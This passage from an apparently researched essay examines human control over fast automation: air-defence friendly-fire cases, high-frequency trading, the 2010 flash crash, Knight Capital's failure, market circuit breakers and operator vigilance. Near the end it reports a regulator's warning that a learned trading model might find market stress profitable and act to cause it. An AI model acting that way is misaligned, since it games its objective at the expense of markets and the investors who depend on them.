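Shootdowns attract attention because they are unusual. To find out how much operators normally contribute, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have used. The catalogue covers 11 short-range systems such as Phalanx, 11 larger-area systems such as Patriot, and six systems for ballistic missile defence.

They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, government announcements, think-tank reports and news articles. For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could find the data, they recorded how quickly the system could respond in automatic mode and how many targets it could handle at once. Five short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, could reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target.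 Russia's longer-range S-400 needed about 9 to 10 seconds and could reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

Bode and Watts also studied the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and two more recent disasters. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176. Iran had just attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq and expected retaliation. Iranian officials said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried and failed to reach superiors for authorisation, and had about 10 seconds to interpret the data.

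Bode and Watts concluded from the catalogue and the cases that human control had become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions, in two senses. The systems were too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and the operators' role had gradually shrunk as each upgrade gave more of the work to the computer. Bode and Watts argue that this minimal role became an unspoken norm because armed forces had accepted these changes, while diplomats were still discussing what human control should require.

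The catalogue is good evidence that automation has become widespread, but weaker evidence about what operators do. Response time measures how fast a machine can fire, not how long a person has to decide. A crew that detects a target a minute away has time to decide whether to fire, even if its gun can fire in six seconds. Bode and Watts acknowledge that manufacturers and governments may exaggerate or conceal what their systems can do, and that they could not see the rules governing the systems' use. Some armed forces may rarely use their systems' automatic functions.

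### What a few failures can show

Bode and Watts included some systems because those systems had shot down airliners, so their study cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Patriot's record in 2003 allows a rough estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. With so few engagements, chance could have had a large effect. If each engagement is independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Ding adds a third case, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile, for a friendly-fire rate of 25% across 12 engagements.

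The error rate is much lower when counted per aircraft instead of per shot. UPI reported that more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day. Suppose 14,000 friendly flights passed within reach of Patriot batteries over two weeks, and the system mistook one in 7,000 for a missile and fired. It would have shot down two friendly aircraft. If Patriot also fired at nine real missiles, two of its 11 shots would have been mistakes.

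In this example, therefore, Patriot almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, but almost one in five of its missile symbols is wrong. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs the second figure. Crews who had heard only that the system was reliable could easily have confused it with the first.

*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports US Central Command's statement that Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. Together with the nine interceptions, this suggests that the system mostly did what its users wanted against ballistic missiles. It does not show that operators were in control, because they had nothing to correct when the system was right.

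A better test would compare the machine's mistakes that operators caught with those they missed. The missed ones become disasters and lead to inquiries, while many of the caught ones probably leave little public record. Hawley mentions reports of near misses in 1991, but only as anecdotes. The known failures show that a veto can fail even when a person has the authority to use it, but they do not support the broader claim that air defence operators usually have no meaningful control.

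### Designers cut off from users

Ding, a political scientist, traces the mistakes to how the US military buys software. In the traditional "waterfall" process, officials and contractors agree on detailed requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. The system's users have little influence until late, when changes are expensive.

Aegis is one of Ding's main examples. Jaffe told him that RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the Navy, which came back for only one meeting, lasting a few hours. The Navy's tests also gave crews clues about where and when threats would appear, so they prepared crews poorly for a confusing battle. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money.

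Ding and Hawley agree that the procurement process contributed to the accidents, but disagree about how much the risk would have fallen with better operators. Ding argues that more experienced Patriot crews could not have reduced it greatly, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is very plausible if the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds. But if they had a minute, training in recognising false alarms might have persuaded them to wait, which the British inquiry thought would probably have saved the aircraft.

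Ding's evidence for his own explanation is also limited. The waterfall process was typical of US military software, so it presumably produced many systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. Its use in the systems that failed does not show that it caused the failures. As a contrast, Ding cites software that the Air Force developed with frequent user feedback and used to plan flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Developers fixed a major problem within 12 hours. But this was one 17-day operation, and scheduling aircraft is very different from identifying targets. Specific design faults, such as the missing altitude indicator on Aegis, are stronger evidence because they are closely connected to the crews' mistakes.

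If Ding is right, requiring more human approval would help less than its supporters hope. An extra person who sees only the same missile symbol is likely to approve the same mistake. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, but the captain of the Vincennes was already in the loop, and the crew that shot down the Tornado probably was too.

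Human approval is more useful when the person approving has information the computer lacks. A battalion officer with a complete picture of friendly flights might have recognised the Tornado despite its faulty transponder. The board also recommended giving operators more awareness of the engagement process and training them on confusing and surprising situations. These changes require designers to find out what operators need before the system is finished.

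### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Similar problems persist. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The other missile missed the second jet, and the ship targeted a third without firing on it.

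The returning jets had appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* (2025) reports that the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles, although "multiple data points" should have indicated that they were friendly. The computer's role therefore differed from Patriot's in 2003. It failed to identify the jets, but the crew made the mistaken identification that led to the attack.

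Investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. US Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who might have corrected a bad decision did not do so effectively. Failed equipment also contributed, according to Air Force Times. According to a report republished by Ubiratã Online, investigators judged the decisions to shoot wrong given all the information available to the captain, but said earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

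More recent losses are weak evidence about human control, because no findings separate human mistakes from technical ones. Friendly fire destroyed three US F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On 4 December, another US aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The F-16's pilot ejected, and the investigation is still under way.

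### Would more time have helped?

The better-documented cases differ in how much time the crew had and how useful more of it would have been:

| Case | Decision window | Mode | Source of the error | Would more time have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | Human decision | Crew misread or confused correct altitude data on a poor display | Possibly, if someone had checked the altitude |
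| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | Unclear, but the crew launched the missile | Broad classification criteria, faulty transponder, missing codes and poor communications | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Automatic, with launchers on standby | False missile track and a misunderstood order | Possibly, if the launchers had stayed on standby |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds | Unclear, probably manual | Operator mistook an airliner for a cruise missile | Possibly, if the operator had reached a superior |
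| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear | Human decision | Jets appeared as unknown, and the crew missed signs that they were friendly | Unclear |

The Tornado shootdown is the strongest case for giving operators more time, because the inquiry found that a delay would probably have changed the computer's classification. With more time, the operator who fired on Flight 752 might also have reached a superior, but only if the communications problem was brief.

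More time would have helped the Vincennes crew less unless they had used it differently. They had already watched the aircraft for four minutes with its altitude available to them. A clear indication that it was climbing, or an officer who checked the altitude independently, might have saved the airliner even if the captain had no more time to decide. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director needed a warning that readying the launchers would cause them to fire.

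## High-frequency trading: markets that move faster than traders

The fastest air defences can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, but on an electronic stock exchange, a firm that reacts to news a hundred-thousandth of a second late may already have lost the trade. In high-frequency trading, computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, so nobody has time to approve each one. Markets are also much better documented than battles, because exchanges record every order. Regulators have spent years trying ways to control trading that nobody can follow as it happens.

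### Why being first pays

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell a share. Each offer, called a limit order, specifies a price and a quantity. If the highest offer to buy is £9.99 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.01, a trader who wants the share immediately pays £10.01, while one who can wait might offer £10.00. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) explain in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. If a new order could match several standing ones, the computer matches it with the best-priced order first, and with the oldest first when prices are equal.

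Many standing offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and earn the difference between the two prices (the spread). News can make a market maker's prices stale. Suppose it is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when a jump in a related market, such as stock index futures, raises their value to £10.05. The market maker will try to cancel the offer, and other firms will try to buy the shares before it does. If one of them succeeds, it gains 4p a share, or £40. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. A firm can win this race even if all the others saw the same news at the same moment and understood it equally well.

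A market maker will usually lose this race even if it is as fast as its rivals. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, point out that if N equally fast firms react, the market maker is trying to cancel and the other N − 1 are trying to buy. A buyer's message therefore arrives first with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 80% with five firms.

Market makers pass these losses on to other investors through a wider spread. Suppose a slow market maker completes nine ordinary trades for each time a rival snipes it, and each piece of news moves the share's value by 5p. If it sells at s pence above the share's value and buys at s pence below, it earns 9s on the ordinary trades and loses 5 − s to the sniper. It breaks even when 9s = 5 − s, so ordinary investors pay 0.5p per share on every trade to cover its losses from sniping.

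Each firm can reduce its losses by becoming faster, but so can its rivals. Firms have built microwave links between cities, placed their computers beside the exchange's and moved trading logic from software into specialised hardware. If they all make similar investments, they all pay for the equipment without gaining a lasting advantage.

### Races measured in microseconds

Standard market data doesn't show these races because it omits failed attempts to buy or cancel, which leave the order book unchanged. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, therefore used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which the regulator had obtained under its legal powers. The data held about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering 350 of Britain's largest listed companies. A single clock at the edge of the exchange's network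 had recorded when each message arrived, to within about a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, and at least one succeeded while at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The maximum gap allowed was typically about 180 microseconds and never more than 500.

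An average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The gap between the winner and the first loser was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. A share's races took up 0.043 seconds a day in total and contained about 22% of its trading volume.

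Chance can explain very few of these races. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs per share per day would, on average, fall within 500 microseconds of each other. The races' share of trading volume is less certain, because it depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a three-millisecond window, it rose to 44%, but a longer window is more likely to include traders who were responding to each other.

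Races were worth only about £2 on average, and six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimated races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion worldwide. The worldwide figure is rougher because it assumes other stock markets resemble London's. They also calculated that eliminating the races would cut 17% from what investors pay to trade immediately.

The gaps between messages show a firm's margin of victory rather than its response time. The fastest response in the London data took 29 microseconds. An alert person needs at least 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, almost 7,000 times as long, and no amount of training could make up the difference.

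But human reaction time explains the races better than it explains automated trading in general. Unlike a crew targeted by a missile, a trader is too slow only because rivals use computers. On the trading floors of the 1990s, a person could profit from news by reacting faster than other people. Aquilina and colleagues credit the change to electronic markets with clear reductions in the cost of trading, most of which seem to have come before firms were competing over microseconds. Firms therefore had good reasons to automate even without a race.

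People still decide what the programs should do, which markets they may enter and how much money they may risk. Staff can watch the results and switch a program off, so they are on the loop for a trading session but out of the loop for any single order.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The danger of this arrangement became obvious on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The main official account is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

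At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with the market already volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the company was protecting itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or on how quickly the program could finish.

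Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume doubled to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Heavy volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that many traders are trying to sell.

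High-frequency traders and other firms bought many of the contracts at first. Some also sold shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, to profit from the price difference, and these sales spread the fall from futures to the stock market. But high-frequency firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell the contracts, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

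By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Further sales could have pushed the price down sharply and triggered stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Those sales could then have triggered more stop orders.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds. A safeguard called Stop Logic had detected that a cascade of stop orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. It then held an auction to set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

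A trader can notice a five-second pause but can hardly find out what caused it in that time. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the feedback between programs and allowing time for new buy orders to accumulate. This is an inference from one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

The pause did not protect individual shares either. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes an early official theory that differing rules made matters worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares while rival exchanges carried on, so sellers could trade there instead. The final report did not treat this as a main cause, but it is a serious problem for any pause that covers only part of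 a market.

How far high-frequency traders caused the crash is still in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues used CFTC records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the crash as before it. They also found that the usual intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

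This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but their normal behaviour could have made it worse. From second to second, they tended to buy when prices were rising and sell when prices were falling, while slower market makers did the reverse. They also often took the last shares or contracts available at a price just before the price moved. These habits do little harm when there are many other buyers, but can speed up a fall when there are few. Aldridge (2026) similarly concludes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

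The study is not fully independent of the official account. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis. Nanex, a market data company, disputed the report's emphasis on the mutual fund's sale. It argued that the fund's selling program had only offered contracts at prices where it had to wait for a buyer. Another study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that this was true of only about half the program's orders. In 2015 US authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the fall. The evidence fits a combination of causes better than a single one. A very large sale reached an unsettled market, and programs working as designed made the fall much steeper.

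### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a diagnosis

The programs in the flash crash moved too fast for anyone to intervene in time. On 1 August 2012, people at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, had far longer to intervene but still failed to stop faulty software before it cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg was part of a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It originally had a counter that stopped it when the customer had received enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

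In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had previously activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, they activated Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it.

From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem.

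Once the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Senior staff soon saw a large position growing in an account that held trades the system could not match to customer orders. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

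Knight's technicians tried to fix the router while it was still sending orders. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

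Faster reflexes would not have helped much, because the technicians did not understand what their action would do. The officer who ordered a Patriot launcher to ready similarly did not know that it would fire. The situation was also very hard to diagnose, because the firm had stopped using the harmful code nine years earlier.

But they could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis by disconnecting the router. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so. If the losses had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. An automatic limit could have blocked orders even sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions, and at the average rate it would have reached that limit in about a second.

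The case also shows that a firm can follow a safety procedure without becoming safe. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it responded by fixing that particular system. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under its market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

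### Controls from microseconds to months

That rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers the shortest timescale. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches an exchange if the order would exceed a credit or capital limit, has an obviously wrong price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. A computer can make these checks in microseconds. People choose the limits in advance, and the firm's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate five months before the failure, although its wording was defective.

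Checks at one firm cannot detect a crash that results from many firms' reasonable orders. Exchanges therefore also use price bands, which block trades too far from a recent price, and circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The main US examples work over very different periods:

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points (2010 setting) | Pause of 5 seconds |
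| A large company's share stays at the edge of its price band, usually 5% from its recent average, for 15 seconds | Pause of 5 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7%, or later 13%, below the previous day's close | Pause of 15 minutes each time |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous day's close | Trading ends for the day |

The five-second pause gives programs time to adjust and new orders time to arrive. In five minutes, a trader can check the news or call a colleague. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a firm to decide whether to keep a strategy running. After the flash crash, an advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

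Exchanges can also pause related markets together. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* describes a newer safeguard at the Chicago exchange. When the exchange pauses a futures contract, it also pauses the options on that contract and keeps them paused for a few seconds after the futures resume. This gives traders time to correct prices that depend on the futures.

Kill switches work on a human timescale. Pressing one cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Some also activate automatically under preset conditions. But a kill switch does not undo completed trades, so the firm may be left with a large position and no program to manage it. Staff who fear this outcome may wait until they have diagnosed the problem, as Knight's did. A written rule to stop trading first makes the decision easier.

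Europe's MiFID II rules have combined several of these controls since 2018. Firms that use trading algorithms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. They must also monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the relevant event. They must test each new algorithm away from the live market before using it, and every year they must assess their systems and test whether they can handle unusually heavy traffic. The testing rules address Knight's original mistake and the monitoring rules address its unread emails, but neither set of rules guarantees that the person who receives an alert will understand it.

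### Do halts calm markets?

A halt may give traders time to think, but the prospect of one can make them sell sooner. If they expect trading to halt when the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do it at 6%. Their sales make a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, its first day in use, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The two thresholds were so close that the first pause probably served partly as a warning to sell before the market closed.

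The US halts of March 2020 are more encouraging. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading paused for 15 minutes each time. The index never fell far enough to close the market early. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The next US threshold was six percentage points away, compared with two in China, so traders had less reason to rush when trading resumed.

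Neither case is conclusive, because halts happen only on unusual days and nobody can observe the same day without one. The exchanges and firms in the working group were also judging a system they had helped design. The evidence is stronger for short pauses during sudden breakdowns among trading programs than for long closures when investors have real reasons to sell. A pause can restore missing orders, but investors selling because of bad news will still have that reason when trading resumes.

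### Trading in batches

Circuit breakers interrupt the race for speed only when it becomes dangerous. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a way to remove most of the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction instead of one at a time. All trades in an auction would be at the same price, and orders that arrived earlier in the interval would get no priority.

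Consider again the market maker who offers 1,000 shares at £10.01 just before their value rises to £10.05. In continuous trading, the fastest sniper pays £10.01. In a batch auction, the market maker can withdraw the offer at any time before the interval ends. If it fails to do so, the snipers have to compete on price:

| Order | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | 1,000 | £10.01 or more |
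| Sniper A buys | 1,000 | £10.05 or less |
| Sniper B buys | 1,000 | £10.04 or less |
| Sniper C buys | 1,000 | £10.03 or less |

The snipers would buy 3,000 shares at £10.03 but only 2,000 at £10.04. At £10.05 only Sniper A is willing to buy, so demand matches supply, and Sniper A gets the shares even if Sniper C's order arrived first. The market maker receives £10.05 a share, their full value, and avoids the £40 loss.

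If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, the faster firm benefits only when news arrives in the last 0.1% of the interval between auctions. Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would encourage market makers to offer more shares, making small flash crashes less likely.

Critics object that batching makes everyone wait. Prices cannot change between auctions, so news takes longer to affect them. Aldridge cites theoretical work suggesting that auctions should match the timing of scheduled news, but should be much more frequent than the news when it arrives unpredictably. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) also objects that batching forces even the most urgent traders to wait and leaves them unsure whether they will be able to trade. These objections are stronger when the interval between auctions is longer. With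 an auction every tenth of a second, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which is trivial for someone buying shares for a pension. A wait of several seconds could be costly for a firm that must quickly offset a trade in another market.

The best real test of replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange did the opposite. On 23 March 2020 it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with South Korean shares and found that market makers lost more to better-timed trades and investors' overall trading costs rose. The effect on how well prices reflected information was mixed. Trading volume also increased, which may help explain why exchanges prefer continuous trading, since they earn money from volume.

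Other analyses of the same change are more favourable to continuous trading. Aldridge cites a 2026 study in which trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little improvement in accuracy for large ones. However, faster traders received more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads fell. Citadel Securities, a major market maker, has a commercial interest in how exchanges operate.

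The findings differ partly because the studies covered different companies. Even Indriawan and colleagues found no overall increase in costs for the less frequently traded shares in their sample. The change also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which the comparison with South Korea can only partly correct for. The evidence from Taiwan therefore supports the claim that batching protects market makers, at least in heavily traded shares, but not the claim that it is better for every company or investor.

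Europe has auctions of this kind alongside continuous trading, but many of them do not set prices independently. A 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), cited by Aldridge, found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets. If every market did this, there would be no prices to copy. Even so, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* reports that ESMA found in April 2026 that continuous public trading had declined between 2022 and 2025, as more trading moved to periodic auctions, closing auctions and deals with individual firms.

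Batching would reduce how much a firm gains by making its programs faster, so firms could spend more effort on checking orders and less on saving microseconds. It would not put people back in control of individual trades, because an interval of 100 milliseconds is still shorter than a human reaction, and even Taiwan's five seconds gave people little time to interpret news.

### Programs that learn

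Newer trading programs are harder to check because nobody writes all their rules. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, an association of market regulators, reported that firms were using AI for algorithmic trading, investment research and market sentiment analysis. The risks it heard about most often included dependence on a few suppliers and problems in how people interact with AI.

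The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised two more specific concerns in April 2025. Firms that rely on similar models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. A model might also learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, even if nobody intended this. Both were warnings, not findings that AI had already caused a crash.

Existing limits on a firm's total position work the same way whether an order comes from a simple rule, a learned model or forgotten code. They would be much less useful against many firms that all stay within their limits while selling the same shares. Learned models are also harder to test, since a model may behave well in past market conditions and badly in new ones. A supervisor may also be unable to tell a model's clever strategy from a fault, as Knight's staff could not tell which code was causing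 the problem.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Unlike a commander whose forces have shot down an aircraft by mistake, market regulators can sometimes reverse the outcome. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. They are reluctant to do this often, because other traders may already have relied on those trades. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six companies' shares, and the firm had to bear most of its losses. Even when trades stand, the losses are financial, and the people affected can receive compensation.

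An exchange can also pause trading for every participant at once. All orders for a contract such as the E-mini pass through one computer, and every trader has accepted the exchange's rules, so no firm falls behind a rival by waiting. A warship's crew cannot pause an incoming missile, and an enemy has no reason to respect a five-second halt, so a side that waits alone gives the other an advantage. Even among stock exchanges, the flash crash raised the concern that if one paused, traders would move to another that was still open.

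The third difference is that a trading system can stop more safely than a ship's defences can. A firm that disconnects may miss profits or be stuck with shares it does not want, but it can usually survive a few minutes out of the market, while a ship that switches off its defences during an attack may not survive. A rule to stop whenever something looks wrong is therefore much easier to give to a trader than to an air defence crew.

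Programs also have clearer limits to enforce in trading than in air defense. A computer can add up a firm's positions and block an order that would take them over $2 million, but it has no equally reliable way to tell whether a radar contact is a missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

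## Endurance: fatigue, long watches and the strain of supervising a machine

A warship near a hostile coast needs someone on watch at every hour. Even when each decision is slow enough for a person to make, the watch may last longer than a person can pay attention. Machines can take over much of this work, but supervising them for hours also requires sustained attention.

### What long missions do to people

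Research reviewed by Chan and colleagues found that sustained attention fell significantly after about seven hours in pilots flying long missions in the single-pilot Swedish Gripen fighter, while their ability to plan and reason held up. This is dangerous because a pilot who can still discuss tactics sensibly seems fit to fly, but may miss a warning light or a new radar contact. Tired people may not notice the change. In other studies in the review, military personnel performed measurably worse while still rating their situation awareness as adequate.

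Sleep restores some abilities sooner than others. After 24 hours awake, Air Force pilots needed three hours of sleep to regain control of their emotions, but eight to regain their attention. A pilot could therefore be calm after a short nap but still inattentive.

The two pilots of a B-2 bomber can take turns resting, which helped make possible a round trip of about 37 hours from Missouri to Iran in June 2025, but a pilot alone in a fighter has nobody to take over. The US Air Force has allowed pilots to take stimulants on some long missions, originally dextroamphetamine and later modafinil. These drugs postpone the need for sleep but do not remove it. They also do little for a pilot's other limits. Chan and colleagues report, for example, that caffeine and modafinil do not substantially change the g-force at which people pass out.

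Staffing a post around the clock takes at least three people working eight-hour shifts, plus others to cover illness and leave. On a ship, they all need bunks, meals, fresh water and safety equipment.

### A ship designed for nobody

DARPA's Defiant, a 180-foot ship completed in February 2025, avoids these problems. The agency built it to show that a ship can operate reliably without a crew. It has no berths, galley or life-support systems and can stay at sea for up to 90 days, according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026), which reports a project supplier's announcement.

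Removing the crew also means that nobody can service the machinery at sea, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core Sea Trials* (2026). A power system planned for trials on the ship therefore has four separate 200-kilowatt units and would keep three-quarters of its power if one failed. Arc, the supplier in MarineLink's report, is developing an electrical system that diagnoses and works around its own faults. It will also let people start high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that once required a technician.

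None of this requires the ship to make important decisions by itself. Like acceleration, endurance is a reason to take people off the vehicle, and people ashore can still direct it while working ordinary shifts and sleeping at home. But their shifts may be very dull. Suppose people supervised such a ship constantly for 90 days, in eight-hour shifts, and it needed their help ten times. They would work 270 shifts, and at least 260 would pass without incident. If six people shared the work, each would deal with fewer than two problems, on average, in three months.

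### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed contacts as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, built a blank white dial with a single hand that jumped forward once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals of 45 seconds to 10 minutes, the hand jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. The test lasted two hours.

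In results Mackworth published in 1948, 25 men missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it appeared within an hour, so it differs from the fatigue caused by lack of sleep and can affect a well-rested supervisor too. Researchers still disagree about whether attention lapses because the task is too dull or because concentrating on it is exhausting.

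The loss for a single watcher was modest, between one and two extra misses in every 12 signals. But Mackworth's signals were frequent compared with faults in a reliable machine, and people miss rare signals more often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Neither experiment tested trained operators with real equipment, so the percentages may not apply to such operators. Still, the results suggest that making a machine more reliable can make its remaining faults harder for a supervisor to catch.

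### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers create much of this difficulty by automating the parts of a job they understand well enough to program and leaving the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine, which people do badly, and take over when it fails. Taking over can be harder than the original job, because machines tend to fail in unusual conditions and the operator must work out what has gone wrong while trying to fix it.

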